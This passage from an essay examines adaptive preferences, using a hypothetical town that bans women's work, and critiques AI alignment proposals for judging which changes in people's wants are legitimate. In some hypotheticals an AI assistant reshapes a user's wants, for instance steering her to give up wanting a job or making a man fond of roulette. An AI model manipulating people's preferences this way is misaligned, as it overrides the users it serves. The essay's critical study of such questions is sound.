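| Wants the ban | Wants it lifted | 3 |
| Wants it lifted | Wants the ban | 4 |

These results would be about adults who had tried both arrangements, not people who had grown up under them. But they would include reasons. A woman in the third row might say that she had expected men to insult her at work and they hadn't. She has learned something, so her change of mind deserves some trust. Another might be unable to explain her change of mind. If she stopped wanting a job soon after the mill closed, that would suggest adaptation.

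*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a real trial of this sort, a randomised study in which people stopped using Facebook before the American elections of 2018. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Hunt Allcott and the other economists who ran the study also found that people used Facebook less after the break. This suggests that their earlier use was partly habit, and that they could judge it better after time away. But they were adults who had agreed to take part, and the break lasted only four weeks.

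It matters who can reverse the trial. If each woman can leave her job, those who dislike work can go home without affecting the others, whereas a town vote to restore the ban would let a majority take the option away from everyone. Individual exit also makes case 3 less of a problem, because the government can let women choose between home and work without deciding which is better. It doesn't satisfy people who can get what they want only if others have fewer options, such as a housewife who loses standing when her neighbours start to earn, or a husband who wants a society in which no wife works.

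Some changes are also hard to reverse. If people who tried heroin for a month wanted to continue, that wouldn't show that heroin was good for them. A girl who was five when the trial began would be ten when it ended, and she couldn't have those years again. A marriage that broke up over a job might not recover when the job ended. And if wants change over a generation, as they seem to have in Germany, a five-year trial might show only the beginning of the change.

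Even the decision to try wider options isn't neutral. We could learn a lot by imposing the ban on towns that don't have it and asking women there whether they came to like it. Almost nobody would propose this, presumably because taking an important option away from someone seems worse than offering her one she may refuse. That is a value judgement, but a much weaker one than the claim that women should work, and some supporters of the ban might accept it.

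### Judging how wants change

Several researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would wish, now ask which changes in people's wants are legitimate instead of which wants are right. They have a practical reason to ask this, since an AI system that talks to millions of people will help shape what they want.

It can be hard even to tell whether someone's wants have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Vijay Keswani and his colleagues asked more than 400 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same question about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Simple AI models trained on people's answers were less accurate when those answers were less stable, and their accuracy also fell over time.

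Some of this could be carelessness. If someone never changes her mind but gives the wrong answer with probability e each time, two of her answers to the same question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). That is about 6 per cent if e is about 3 per cent, and about 20 per cent if e is about 11 per cent. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model of each person's decisions in each session, and several of these models shifted significantly, so carelessness may not be the whole explanation. They want AI systems to follow legitimate changes in people's moral views and ignore changes due to inattention or bias. But the numbers don't show which changes are legitimate, so whoever trains the system would have to decide.

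The finding also matters for the trial of women's work. If 10 in 100 women changed their answers between two interviews for no particular reason, five in each direction, the total wanting work would stay the same. But the trial would appear to have led five women to want work and five to stop wanting it. The government would also need to interview women in towns that kept the ban, to find out how often people change their answers without the trial.

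*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences. We expect a music tutor to change a pupil's tastes, but we would object if a bank clerk did. The retired teacher's assistant might be allowed to suggest a concert but not to spend weeks making him fond of roulette. Such norms can explain why one change is acceptable and another of the same size is not, which a formula based only on size can't do.

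Under this proposal, everyone with a stake in the role negotiates and agrees on its norms. In the woman's town, those with a stake in an assistant for housewives would include husbands, employers and the housewives themselves. If they all grew up under the ban, they might readily agree that the assistant shouldn't mention jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that a fair negotiation must give the women real bargaining power. That seems right, but then somebody has to decide what makes the negotiation fair before anyone can trust its result.

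*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning institutions along with AI systems, so it doesn't have to take the ban as given. Its central idea is a "thick" model of value, which represents people's values and norms in more detail than a list of preferences and distinguishes lasting values from passing wishes. As Kanwal and Tran describe it, people should be able to use these values to justify decisions at each level, from the technology to the institution. They think the proposal describes what coherence would look like but gives no mechanism for achieving it.

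This approach would probably catch an app that makes people crave something they don't value. It may help the woman less, because an adapted value can last a lifetime while the wish for a job comes and goes. People would decide which changes were legitimate by giving reasons that fit their shared values, so their decisions would depend heavily on who helped write those values down.

Kanwal and Tran's own proposal is more formal. They describe a person's preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They treat these preferences as something that changes over time, partly in response to the AI, and they want the AI to improve her well-being only in ways that respect certain limits. One limit is on inner conflict. If D is the amount of disagreement between her layers at time t, the AI must keep

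Σ γᵗD ≤ ε,

where γ is at most 1 and reduces the weight of later conflict, and ε is the total amount allowed.

This limit could favour resignation. Suppose the ban has ended and the woman wants a job, but she also thinks of herself as someone who stays at home. Her conflict, D, is 0.5 a month, γ is 1 and the limit, ε, is 2. If the AI helps her give up the wish, the conflict ends after three months, for a total of 1.5. If it helps her find a job and gradually change her idea of herself, the conflict lasts six months, for a total of 3. Only the first is within the limit. A woman who had adapted perfectly to the ban would also be within it, because she would have no conflict.

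Another limit is that the person should not reject what happened when she looks back with the preferences she has at the end. This would rule out many changes that people regret. But the woman might look back with approval whether she gave up her wish or had her career, which is case 3 again. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and protect people's ability to act under uncertainty, which might stop the AI from talking her out of the job. These limits would be less likely to help if her relatives talked her out of it and the AI only had to prevent conflict.

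This proposal gives the woman's later self a say, but other people set its terms. Kanwal and Tran leave designers and institutions to decide how the AI presents information and frames people's options. Someone also has to choose ε and decide how to measure conflict between the layers. If the town's own officials make these choices, they may treat a woman's wish for a job as the conflict to reduce.
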